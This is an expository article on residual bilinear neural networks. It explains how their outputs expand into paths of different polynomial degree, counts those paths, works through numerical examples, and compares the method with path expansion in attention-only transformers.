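# Path expansion of residual bilinear networks into terms of different polynomial degree

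## What are bilinear layers, skip connections and paths?

A residual bilinear network is a neural network in which each layer multiplies two linear maps of its input and adds the result to that input. Because the network only adds and multiplies, its output is a polynomial in its input and can be expanded into a sum of terms. Each term corresponds to one route through the layers and is called a path, so this expansion is called path expansion. Paths differ in degree, which is the number of copies of the input they multiply together, so a single network contains linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree terms.

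These networks are used mostly in research. In *CP-MLPs*, Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026) study bilinear layers as a clean quadratic base case and note that they are less common in modern large language models than similar layers with an extra nonlinearity. Interest in bilinear networks comes largely from interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes and find polynomials easier to analyze than the usual activation functions.

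### The bilinear layer

The standard nonlinear layer in a language model, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, multiplies its input vector by a matrix, applies a fixed function to every coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A bilinear layer gets its nonlinearity from a product instead:

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

In a bilinear layer, the matrices L and R each map the input x to a vector of hidden units, ⊙ denotes the coordinate-by-coordinate product of those two vectors, and D maps the product to the output. Many current models use gated linear units, which differ from bilinear layers only in applying an activation function to one of the two vectors before the multiplication.

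Suppose a layer with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has the matrices L = [1 0; 1 1], R = [0 1; 1 −1] and D = [4 1; 0 1], with semicolons between rows. For the input x = (3, 1), Lx is (3, 4) and Rx is (1, 2). Their elementwise product is (3, 8). Multiplying by D gives 4·3 + 8 = 20 for the first output and 8 for the second. For any input (x₁, x₂), the two outputs are x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂² and x₁² − x₂².

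Every term here has degree two. Doubling the input to (6, 2) therefore quadruples the output to (80, 32), and flipping the sign of the input changes nothing. A layer like this cannot pass on the sign of a feature, let alone a linear function of it. The usual remedy is a constant coordinate: replace x by (1, x), so that the layer can multiply a feature by 1 as well as by another feature. This amounts to giving both linear maps a bias:

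(Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c) = (Lx) ⊙ (Rx) + c ⊙ (Lx) + b ⊙ (Rx) + b ⊙ c

The right-hand side has a quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. How much the biases matter in practice seems to depend on the task. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) omits biases from most of its models because this did not hurt performance, but reports that they helped greatly on a toy task where the network had to learn a threshold. It also reports that training often fails to use the extra freedom biases provide.

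### One output as xᵀQx

A single hidden unit computes (l·x)(r·x), where l and r are the matching rows of L and R. That product equals xᵀ(l rᵀ)x, a quadratic form whose matrix is the outer product of the two rows. An output is a weighted sum of hidden units, so it too has a matrix. For the first output of the example, the weights 4 and 1 from D give

4·[0 1; 0 0] + [1 −1; 1 −1] = [1 3; 1 −1]

and indeed xᵀ[1 3; 1 −1]x at (3, 1) is 9 + 9 + 3 − 1 = 20. Pearce and colleagues use the name interaction matrix for this object, since the entry in row j and column k sets how strongly the product of inputs j and k counts towards the output. Stack the matrices for all the outputs and the result is a three-way array of numbers, a third-order tensor:

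Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ

The index i runs over outputs, j and k over inputs, and h over hidden units. Sharkey (2023) pointed out in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that the tensor describes the layer completely. The layer is nonlinear only because it feeds the same x into both input slots.

Feeding in the same vector twice makes part of the tensor redundant. In the matrix [1 3; 1 −1], the product x₁x₂ appears with weight 3 and x₂x₁ with weight 1, but only their total of 4 affects the output, so [1 2; 2 −1] gives the same output. In general, any square matrix M splits into a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(M − Mᵀ). The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so it is zero and only the symmetric part contributes. From here on, Q means the symmetric matrix.

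The converse holds as well. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the fact that symmetric tensors and polynomials correspond one to one: two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts agree, however different their weight matrices look. Swapping L and R is the most obvious case. A less obvious one is that the first output of the example factors as

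x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂² = (x₁ + (2 + √5)x₂)(x₁ + (2 − √5)x₂)

so a single hidden unit could compute it, where the example spends two. Arefin and colleagues prove the general rule. One hidden unit with rows u and v contributes a multiple of ½(uvᵀ + vuᵀ), which has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The smallest number of units that can produce Q is therefore the number of its positive eigenvalues or the number of its negative ones, whichever is larger. The sum x₁² + x₂² needs two units; the difference x₁² − x₂² needs one. An individual hidden unit is thus a somewhat arbitrary thing to interpret, and the symmetric tensor is a better one.

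The symmetric tensor also gives the layer a two-input version. Define

B(x, y) = ½ D((Lx) ⊙ (Ry) + (Ly) ⊙ (Rx))

Output i of B(x, y) is xᵀQᵢy. B is linear in each argument when the other is fixed, swapping x and y does not change its value, and B(x, x) is the original layer.

### Skip connections and the residual stream

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) writes the building block as y = F(x) + x, where F is the function the layer computes. The addition needs no parameters if the input and output have the same length. Otherwise, a linear projection has to match their lengths. For a bilinear layer, the block becomes x + B(x, x). In the running example, (3, 1) turns into (3, 1) + (20, 8) = (23, 9).

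When several such blocks are stacked, the vector passed from one block to the next is the sum of the original input vector and the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes an output, and adds that output to the stream. An early layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

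If the input includes a constant coordinate equal to 1, a skip connection is itself a bilinear operation, since 1·xⱼ is a product of two inputs. A wide enough bilinear layer could therefore absorb its own skip connection. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stack bilinear layers without skip connections and use only the constant. They include it because a stack with neither contains only terms of the highest degree. They expect such a stack to generalise badly, because real problems often depend on low-degree terms. Skip connections also supply low-degree terms, and keep them easy to recognise as separate paths.

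### Four paths through two linear layers

Routes are easiest to see when the layers are linear. Let the first layer multiply by a matrix A₁ and the second by A₂, each with a skip connection. The first block turns x into x + A₁x = (1 + A₁)x, where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The second does the same with A₂, so the whole network is

(1 + A₂)(1 + A₁)x = x + A₁x + A₂x + A₂A₁x

Each of the four terms corresponds to a path through the network. The input can skip both layers, pass through only the first, pass through only the second, or pass through both in order. For example, let A₁ = [0 1; 0 0], which copies the second coordinate into the first, and A₂ = [0 0; 1 0], which copies the first into the second. Starting from (3, 1), the paths contribute, in the same order, (3, 1), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 1), which add up to (4, 5). Running the network layer by layer gives the same result, with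 (4, 1) after the first layer and (4, 5) after the second. The last path's contribution, (0, 1), is the part of the second layer's output that depends on the first layer's output.

Each added layer doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can either skip the new layer or go through it, so n layers have 2ⁿ paths. The effect of a path is a single matrix, the product of the matrices along it. Elhage and colleagues based their analysis of small transformers on rewriting a product over layers as a sum over end-to-end paths in this way. They left MLP layers out of those models, partly because they had had much less success understanding MLPs.

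### Why a bilinear layer splits and a ReLU layer does not

The linear example works because a linear layer treats a sum piece by piece: A₂(x + A₁x) is A₂x plus A₂A₁x. With a ReLU layer this step fails. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, unrolled a residual network for image recognition and also counted 2ⁿ paths, but their formula for three blocks contains

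f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

and there the algebra stops. The three contributions sit inside f₃ together. Their paths are routes in a wiring diagram, useful for asking what happens when one deletes a layer, but they are not separate terms that sum to the output.

A bilinear layer does split. Because B is linear in each slot, feeding it a sum gives

B(a + b, a + b) = B(a, a) + 2B(a, b) + B(b, b)

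exactly as (a + b)² does in school algebra. In the running example, write (3, 1) as a = (3, 0) plus b = (0, 1). Then B(a, a) = (9, 9), 2B(a, b) = (12, 0) and B(b, b) = (−1, −1), and the total is (20, 8) as before. The price compared with a linear layer is the middle term. It belongs to neither a nor b but to the pair, which is why paths through bilinear layers branch into trees where paths through linear layers form chains.

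When the input to a bilinear layer is a sum of pieces, the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one piece or a pair, however many pieces there are. A ReLU layer's output can always be split this way for two pieces a and b, by defining the middle term as whatever is left after treating a and b separately, but the split can fail with three. For example, a ReLU applied to the sum of 1, 1 and −1 outputs 1. Applied to each piece separately, it gives 1, 1 and 0. The leftover is 0 for the pair (1, 1) and −1 for each of the two pairs (1, −1), so the single and pair terms add up to 0. The missing 1 comes from all three pieces acting together. For the squaring function, the simplest bilinear unit, the single terms add up to 3 and the pair terms to 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, which gives 1, the square of the sum. Sharkey calls bilinear layers "additively pairwise nonlinear" and standard MLPs "fully nonlinear".

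Sharkey also explains this more intuitively by treating either kind of layer as a linear map Wx whose coordinates are each rescaled by a second vector m(x). In a ReLU layer, m(x) is a pattern of ones and zeros, and in general the only way to find the pattern is to run the input through the layer and see which units come out positive. While the pattern stays fixed, the layer is linear and can be split across a sum of inputs, but the pattern depends on the whole sum. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is Lx, which is linear in x and so can also be split across the sum.

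### Why interpretability researchers want this

The identities above are algebraic and hold for any weights, trained or random. They describe a network by its weights alone. Most current interpretability methods run a network on a dataset and study its activations, so they can miss behaviour that the dataset never triggers. For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a backdoor into a classifier of house-number images, so that it answered "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. Comparing the original and backdoored models on clean images did not reveal the change, but comparing their weight tensors revealed it and traced it to the class 9.

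That experiment detects a difference between two networks but doesn't show how either one works. The best early evidence that bilinear networks can be interpreted comes from single layers. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task from a public challenge, which was to label a handwritten digit "true" if it resembles a certain secret image or that image's negative. They decomposed the interaction matrix for "true minus false" into eigenvectors, which turns xᵀQx into a sum of terms λ(v·x)². One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. Its term fits the labeling rule because (v·x)² is large whether x matches v or its opposite. Earlier solvers had needed several methods and knowledge of the dataset, though they were working on the original, non-bilinear network. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues still needed data, because they took the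 output directions to decompose from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn features from activations.

The idea of combining bilinear layers with path expansion goes back to Sharkey's 2023 note, which put a bilinear layer into the transformer framework of Elhage and colleagues. In a one-layer transformer, the bilinear layer receives the sum of the token's own embedding and what the attention heads bring in from other tokens. Expanding over that sum gives terms in which neither, one or both of the layer's inputs have passed through a head. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, applied part of this to a one-layer model trained on children's stories. A token's interaction with itself can be added to the skip path without approximation, and they used the sum to find the model's top continuations of "girl", which include "named", "who" and "nodded".

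The same workshop paper sketched how a deeper stack of bilinear layers unfolds into a tree, and warned that the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers. Sharkey had stopped at one layer, leaving the expressions for two and for N layers as "lengthy exercises for the reader". *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes interpretability as the least developed area of its subject after tokenization.

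## How does a residual stack expand into terms of different degree?

Without attention heads to keep track of, the two-layer case takes only a few lines. Let r₁ be the residual stream after the first layer and r₂ the stream after the second. The first layer adds its output to x:

r₁ = x + B₁(x, x)

The second layer receives r₁ in both of its input slots and adds its output to r₁:

r₂ = r₁ + B₂(r₁, r₁)

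Substituting the first line into the second gives

r₂ = x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x + B₁(x, x), x + B₁(x, x))

B₂ splits over this sum into a term for x, a term for B₁(x, x) and two equal mixed terms:

r₂ = x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x))

The terms have degree 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, which is the number of copies of x in each. The equation is exact for any weights and any x.

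Both layers are quadratic, but a cubic term arises because B₂ can take one input directly from x, through the skip connection, and the other from the first layer. If both inputs had to come from the same place, the second layer could only turn degree 1 into 2 and degree 2 into 4. The cubic path can be drawn as a tree with B₂ at the root. One child of B₂ is a leaf x, and the other is B₁, which has two leaves. The degree of a path is its number of leaves, which is three here.

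The factor 2 counts this tree and its mirror image, in which x and B₁(x, x) have swapped slots. Sharkey's formula for a one-layer transformer keeps such mirror images separate, with one group of terms for what the attention heads send into the layer's first input matrix and another for what they send into the second. When B is in its symmetric form, the mirror images have the same value and can be added together.

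One can also read the expansion as a Taylor series that stops. For any smooth layer f₂ after a layer f₁,

f₂(x + f₁) = f₂(x) + f₂′(x)f₁ + ½f₂″(x)[f₁, f₁] + …

and in general the series goes on forever. *On residual network depth* (2025) expands general residual networks by the number of blocks a term passes through, and finds the terms beyond the second order much harder to interpret, because they involve all the higher derivatives of the blocks. A bilinear layer has no derivatives beyond the second. Its three Taylor terms are B₂(x, x), 2B₂(x, f₁) and B₂(f₁, f₁), and those are the terms above. Trees turn up in the general case too: *Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks* (2024) proves an expansion of a network's output over rooted trees, which reduces to the ordinary Taylor series in the simplest case. There a node may have any number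 of branches. In a bilinear network it has exactly two.

### A numerical check

Take the example layer from before as the first layer, so that B₁(x, x) = (x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂², x₁² − x₂²). For the second layer, let L = [0 1; 1 0], R = [0 1; 0 1], and D the identity. Then

B₂(x, x) = (x₂², x₁x₂)

and the two-input version is B₂(x, y) = (x₂y₂, ½(x₁y₂ + x₂y₁)). Here are the five terms for the input (3, 1) and for twice that input:

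| Term | Degree | At (3, 1) | At (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | (3, 1) | (6, 2) |
| B₁(x, x) | 2 | (20, 8) | (80, 32) |
| B₂(x, x) | 2 | (1, 3) | (4, 12) |
| 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) | 3 | (16, 44) | (128, 352) |
| B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) | 4 | (64, 160) | (1024, 2560) |
| Sum | | (104, 216) | (1242, 2958) |

Running the network layer by layer gives the same result. The first layer turns (3, 1) into (23, 9). The second computes (9², 23·9) = (81, 207) and adds it to (23, 9), which gives (104, 216).

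Doubling the input multiplies each term by 2 to the power of its degree. One can therefore separate the degrees from the outside, by rescaling the input and watching how the output grows, but this cannot separate B₁(x, x) from B₂(x, x). The first output coordinate, written as a polynomial and grouped by degree, is

x₁ + (x₁² + 4x₁x₂) + (2x₁²x₂ − 2x₂³) + (x₁² − x₂²)²

The x₂² terms cancel in the quadratic group because the first layer's quadratic path contributes −x₂² and the second layer's contributes x₂². The sum of all paths of one degree, called the degree component, is determined by the function the network computes. How that sum divides among paths depends on the weights, which makes it harder to say how much one path contributes.

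A single path can also contain many monomials such as x₁²x₂. With 256 inputs, there are 2,829,056 different cubic monomials, and the path 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) can include all of them in each output using only the weights of the two layers.

The terms are not independent, however. B₁ appears in three of the five, so training cannot adjust the cubic term without also affecting the others. Some polynomial networks avoid this by using separate weight matrices for each degree. *Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks* (Chrysos, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a block and notes that sharing weights across degrees saves parameters but limits what the model can express.

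Sharing can also go further than it does here. *Bilinear residual Neural Network for the identification and forecasting of dynamical systems* (2017) describes an early network of this type, in which one small network, containing a linear part and a product of two linear maps, appears four times in a residual arrangement modelled on a standard method for solving differential equations. Products suit that task because the equations of physical systems often multiply two variables. If a plain two-layer residual stack used the same layer B twice, its two quadratic paths would be equal, and the expansion would shrink to

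x + 2B(x, x) + 2B(x, B(x, x)) + B(B(x, x), B(x, x))

### Counting the paths

A path through L layers either skips layer L, in which case it is a path through the first L − 1 layers, or ends with layer L multiplying two such paths together. If p is the number of paths, then

p_L = p_{L−1} + p_{L−1}²

To keep track of degree as well, let p be a polynomial in a bookkeeping variable t, where the coefficient of t^d is the number of paths of degree d. This works because multiplying two paths adds their degrees, just as multiplying powers of t adds exponents. With no layers there is one path, x itself, so p₀ = t. Then

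p₁ = t + t²

p₂ = (t + t²) + (t + t²)² = t + 2t² + 2t³ + t⁴

p₃ = t + 3t² + 6t³ + 9t⁴ + 10t⁵ + 8t⁶ + 4t⁷ + t⁸

These polynomials count mirror images separately, so the cubic term of the two-layer network counts as two paths. Entry *A122888* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the coefficients for up to ten layers. They come from repeatedly substituting x + x² into itself, which is a residual bilinear network on a single number. Every path in that network contributes a power of x with coefficient 1, so the network outputs its number of paths when the input is 1.

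| Layers | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 and up | Highest degree | All paths | Mirror images merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 42 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 30 | 1,759 | 16 | 1,806 | 230 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 70 | 3,263,346 | 32 | 3,263,442 | 26,795 |

The total roughly squares with each layer. In a comment on the OEIS entry for these totals, *a(n) = a(n-1)^2 + a(n-1), a(0)=1*, Donald Knuth notes that the total for L layers is the integer just below θ^(2^L) − ½, where θ is about 1.598. For twelve layers, the total has 834 digits, whereas twelve linear layers with skip connections have 4,096 paths.

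Merging mirror images helps less than one might hope. Out of q paths one can form q(q + 1)/2 unordered pairs, counting pairs of a path with itself, so the merged count follows

q_L = q_{L−1} + q_{L−1}(q_{L−1} + 1)/2 = q_{L−1}(q_{L−1} + 3)/2

OEIS's *A006893* lists the same sequence, described as the number of rooted trees of a given height in which every node has one or two branches. A node with one branch corresponds to skipping a layer, and a node with two corresponds to a multiplication. Each layer still roughly squares the merged count and halves the result.

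Merging is valid because swapping the two inputs of any one layer leaves the path's value unchanged. Every leaf holds the same x, so other rearrangements of the leaves also leave the value unchanged, but they are harder to exploit. The four leaves of the tree B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) can be rearranged in 24 ways, and only 8 of those come from swapping the inputs of individual layers. The other 16 can change the value when the leaves hold different vectors. In the numerical example, if a = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), then B₂(B₁(a, a), B₁(c, c)) = (−1, −1), while B₂(B₁(a, c), B₁(a, c)) = (0, 0). Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues only symmetrise each layer separately, because averaging over all rearrangements would require building the full tensor and would destroy its tree structure.

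### Why there are few low-degree paths

Numbers like these make the full expansion useless as a list for all but the shallowest networks. Riggs (2026), in the discussion below *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, expects that splitting such models into terms of different order would fail for this reason, an "exponential blow up of polynomial terms". That seems right for the whole expansion, but the blow-up happens at high degree. The left-hand columns of the table grow slowly, and one can count them directly:

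- There is one path of degree 1, the one that skips every layer.
- There are L paths of degree 2, one for each layer.
- A path of degree 3 needs an earlier layer i and a later layer j, as in B_j(x, B_i(x, x)). There are L(L − 1)/2 such pairs, and the mirror images double this to L(L − 1).

A network with L layers has 1 + L + L(L − 1) = L² + 1 paths of degree at most 3. For twelve layers, this gives 145 paths, or 79 after merging mirror images.

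Degree 4 brings in two tree shapes. The balanced shape multiplies two products, as in B₃(B₁(x, x), B₂(x, x)), and the lopsided shape multiplies by x at every step, as in B₃(x, B₂(x, B₁(x, x))). In a three-layer network the nine paths of degree 4 are

B₂(B₁, B₁) + B₃(B₁, B₁) + B₃(B₂, B₂) + 2B₃(B₁, B₂) + 4B₃(x, B₂(x, B₁))

where B₁ inside another layer is short for B₁(x, x), and likewise for B₂. The coefficient of a path doubles at every multiplication whose two inputs differ. For L layers, the number of paths of degree 4 is L(L − 1)(2L − 3)/2, which is 1,386 when L is 12.

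We can bound the count for any degree by writing each path as a word of layer numbers. This method is based on a comment by Joel Lewis in the OEIS entry. A leaf is the empty word. A multiplication by layer j becomes the word for its left branch, then j, then the word for its right branch. For example, B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) becomes 21, its mirror image becomes 12, and B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) becomes 121. A path of degree d gives a word of length d − 1. The only rule is that a larger number must appear between any two copies of the same number, because two separate uses of one layer can only be combined by a later layer.

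The largest number in a word occurs only once and is the root of the tree. Splitting the word there and repeating the step on each side recovers the rest of the tree. Every word without repeated numbers obeys the rule, so there are at least L(L − 1)⋯(L − d + 2) paths of degree d, and at most L^(d−1), the number of all words of length d − 1. For ten layers and degree 4, the bounds are 720 and 1,000, and the exact number is 765.

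So at any fixed degree, the number of paths grows like a power of the number of layers. This gives an analysis by degree a starting point, although the count doesn't measure how large the terms are. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe comparing the individual paths of a deep network as a natural next step for their method, which so far compares whole networks and single outputs.

### Degree, depth and the number of multiplications

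In a linear stack, the number of layers on a path fully measures its complexity. In a bilinear stack, a path's complexity has at least two measures, degree and depth, where depth is the largest number of layers between the output and any leaf. Paths of the same degree can have different depths. For example, the balanced path B₃(B₁(x, x), B₂(x, x)) and the lopsided path B₃(x, B₂(x, B₁(x, x))) both have degree 4, but the balanced one has depth 2 and the lopsided one has depth 3.

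The degree of a path determines its number of multiplications. Each multiplication joins two branches into one, so joining d leaves into a single output takes d − 1 of them. A layer counts each time it is used, so B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) has three multiplications but only two layers. Scaling the output of every layer by a factor λ therefore multiplies a path of degree d by λ^(d−1), so the order of a term in *On residual network depth* is its degree minus one. That paper gives a lower bound of "n choose k" terms of order k for a network of n blocks. For a bilinear network with mirror images merged, the bound is exact at order 2. At order 3 it is lower than the true count, because it omits repeated uses of a layer and counts only one of the two tree shapes.

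A path of depth k has a degree between k + 1 and 2^k. The lower end belongs to lopsided trees, which multiply by x at every step, and the upper end to fully balanced ones. For three layers, the 42 paths are spread out as follows:

| Depth | Degree 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | | | | | |
| 1 | | 3 | | | | | | |
| 2 | | | 6 | 5 | | | | |
| 3 | | | | 4 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

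Depth and degree agree as measures of a path's simplicity up to degree 3 but differ from degree 4 on, so keeping only the simple paths could mean limiting either one. There are 1 + L(L + 1)(2L + 1)/6 paths of depth at most 2, since layer j can multiply any two of the j paths of depth at most 1 that reach it. With twelve layers, there are 651 such paths, all of degree 4 or less. A cutoff at degree 4 keeps those 651 and adds 880 lopsided paths of depth 3.

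### Skip connections as products with 1

Since a skip connection is a product with the constant coordinate, a residual network on x is also a plain stack of bilinear layers on (1, x). In the numerical example, the first coordinate after the first layer is x₁ + x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂². With the inputs in the order 1, x₁, x₂, this is a quadratic form with the interaction matrix

[0 ½ 0; ½ 1 2; 0 2 −1]

At (1, 3, 1) it gives 3 + 9 + 12 − 1 = 23, as it should. The lower right block is the old interaction matrix, and the two entries of 1/2 along the edge represent the skip connection. The layer also needs an extra output that computes 1·1, so that the next layer receives a constant input. In terms of L, R and D, the rewriting requires one additional hidden unit for each coordinate of the residual stream and one for the constant.

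Unfolding the plain stack gives a single full binary tree. Each layer takes two inputs, both outputs of the layer below, so L layers give 2^L leaves, each holding (1, x). Every multiplication in the tree follows one of three rules. Multiplying 1 by 1 gives 1. Multiplying 1 by a vector u gives ½u, and multiplying them in the opposite order gives the other ½u. Multiplying two vectors u and v gives B(u, v).

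The paths of the residual network correspond to different choices of which leaves supply x and which supply 1. Two layers have four leaves and therefore 16 choices:

| Leaves that supply x | Number of choices | Sum of their contributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | the constant 1 |
| One | 4 | x |
| Two, in the same half of the tree | 2 | B₁(x, x) |
| Two, in different halves | 4 | B₂(x, x) |
| Three | 4 | 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) |
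| All four | 1 | B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) |

In the second row, for example, each choice contributes ¼x, because each layer multiplies the vector by 1 and halves it. The four contributions add up to x.

Dooms and colleagues use the tree form to analyse their networks, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend it to layers of other degrees. Their bilinear attention layer has degree 5, and stacking layers multiplies their degrees, so two of them reach degree 25. All the nodes on one level of the tree are copies of the same layer, so the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of layers, even though the number of leaves grows exponentially.

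Without skip connections or a constant, every leaf must supply x, so only the term of degree 2^L remains (the last row of the table). The output in the numerical example would then be (64, 160) instead of (104, 216).

### Adding biases

With biases, a layer computes B(x, x) + Ax + c, where A is a matrix and c a constant vector, so that both inputs of a multiplication can now be constants. Expanding two residual layers of this kind gives 19 terms even with mirror images merged. Four are constant, six linear, six quadratic, two cubic and one quartic. The linear ones are

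x, A₁x, A₂x, A₂A₁x, 2B₂(x, c₁) and 2B₂(A₁x, c₁)

A term's degree still equals the number of leaves that supply x, but it no longer equals the number of multiplications plus one. For example, 2B₂(x, c₁) contains one multiplication but is linear in x. The formula L² + 1 also fails. The number of constant terms alone now roughly squares with each layer, because every pair of constants in the stream produces another constant.

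Most of this growth is only bookkeeping, and regrouping the terms removes it. Run the network once on the input 0 and record the residual stream s after each layer. For any other input, write the stream as s + u, where u is the deviation from that recorded run. Layer ℓ then turns u into

W_ℓ u + B_ℓ(u, u), with W_ℓ u = u + A_ℓ u + 2B_ℓ(s_{ℓ−1}, u)

The deviation starts out as x and passes through a stack without biases. The only change is that the skip connection now multiplies by a matrix W instead of copying its input. All the earlier counts hold again, and the 19 terms collapse into one constant vector and five paths:

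s₂ + W₂W₁x + W₂B₁(x, x) + B₂(W₁x, W₁x) + 2B₂(W₁x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x))

The "linear path" is now less simple, because W₂W₁x includes every effect the biases have on x throughout the network, such as the product of x with a constant from an earlier layer.

### Networks whose degree grows more slowly

The degree doubles with each layer because the layer's own input goes into both slots of the bilinear map. *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2020) presents this as an advantage, since N stacked quadratic polynomials reach degree 2^N with far fewer parameters than a single polynomial of that degree would need. *Ladder Polynomial Neural Networks* (2021) instead reserves one slot for the original input x. Each layer multiplies a linear map of the previous layer's output by a linear map of x, which raises the degree by one, so L layers reach only degree L + 1.

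Chrysos and colleagues give a recursion for Π-nets, another family of polynomial networks, that combines this idea with skip connections. Without its bias term, each step computes h + (Ax) ⊙ (Sh), where h is the previous step's output and A and S are matrices. A path either skips the step or multiplies by x once more, so it never multiplies two long branches together. One side of every multiplication is a single leaf, which makes the trees effectively chains. If h starts as a linear function of x, then p_L = t(1 + t)^L. This gives 2^L paths, as in a linear stack, and the number of paths of each degree is a binomial coefficient. Four steps have 16 paths of degree 1 to 5, while four residual bilinear layers have 1,806 paths of degree 1 to 16.

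## How does this compare with path expansion in attention-only transformers?

Elhage and colleagues developed path expansion for attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers. Each path is a chain, as in a stack of linear layers, but only because the expansion holds the attention patterns fixed.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate residual stream for each token. An MLP layer, bilinear or not, works on one stream at a time, while an attention layer carries information between streams. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the streams. To the stream of token i, a head adds

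Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream of token j. The matrix W_OV determines what the head copies from a token, and the attention pattern A determines which tokens it copies from. The weights Aᵢⱼ are never negative, add up to 1 for each i, and are 0 for tokens that come after i. To obtain them, the head computes a score xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ for each pair of tokens and applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum.

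If the pattern consisted of constants, the head would be linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice on the same text, recording all the attention patterns in the first run and reusing them in the second. Every head is then a linear map. Write a₁, …, a_H for the heads of the first layer and b₁, …, b_H for those of the second. The two-layer network becomes

(1 + b₁ + … + b_H)(1 + a₁ + … + a_H)x = x + Σ aₘx + Σ bₙx + Σ bₙaₘx

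Expanding a two-layer attention-only transformer with H heads per layer gives one direct path, 2H paths through a single head, and H² paths through one head in each layer, for a total of (1 + H)². With twelve heads per layer, there are 169 paths.

Suppose each stream is a single number, the streams of three tokens start at 3, 2 and 4, and each layer has one head, which adds the previous token's number to the current token's. The first layer turns the third stream into 4 + 2 = 6 and the second stream into 2 + 3 = 5. The second layer adds these together, so the third stream becomes 11. The direct path contributes 4 of this, each head on its own contributes 2, and the path through both heads contributes 3. That 3 comes from two tokens back, although each head copies only from the previous token.

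### What the three kinds of chain do

Multiplying each path by an embedding matrix W_E at the start and an unembedding matrix W_U at the end turns tokens into logits, one score for each possible next token. The direct path becomes W_U W_E. Its output depends only on the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack".

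A path through one head involves the current token, an earlier token from which the head copies, and the predicted token. For example, a head can raise the probability of "mind" when the current token is "in" and an earlier one is "keep". The attention pattern depends on the current and earlier tokens, while the matrix W_U W_OV W_E links the earlier token to the prediction. Because of this separation, a head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

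"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, meaning they raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. The evidence was that W_U W_OV W_E had mainly positive eigenvalues for these heads, although a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the probability of some tokens it receives.

A path through two heads behaves like a single head, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns, and its W_OV is the product of their W_OV matrices. It could combine "the previous clause" with "the subject of the clause", for example. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do the latter. The number of virtual heads made from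 two heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number made from three grows with the cube. The number of low-degree paths in a residual bilinear stack grows at similar rates.

### The term-importance test

Having so many virtual heads would matter little if they contributed nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested this by measuring the loss, which is the model's average prediction error, with chains of different lengths switched on. Computing every chain separately would be very slow, so they reran the model and swapped in outputs from earlier runs:

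1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it with the saved patterns. Save the output of each head, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it with the saved patterns again. Save the new output of each head, but add the output from the previous run in its place. The direct path and the single heads now reach the logits. Record the loss.
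4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition lets in chains with one more head.

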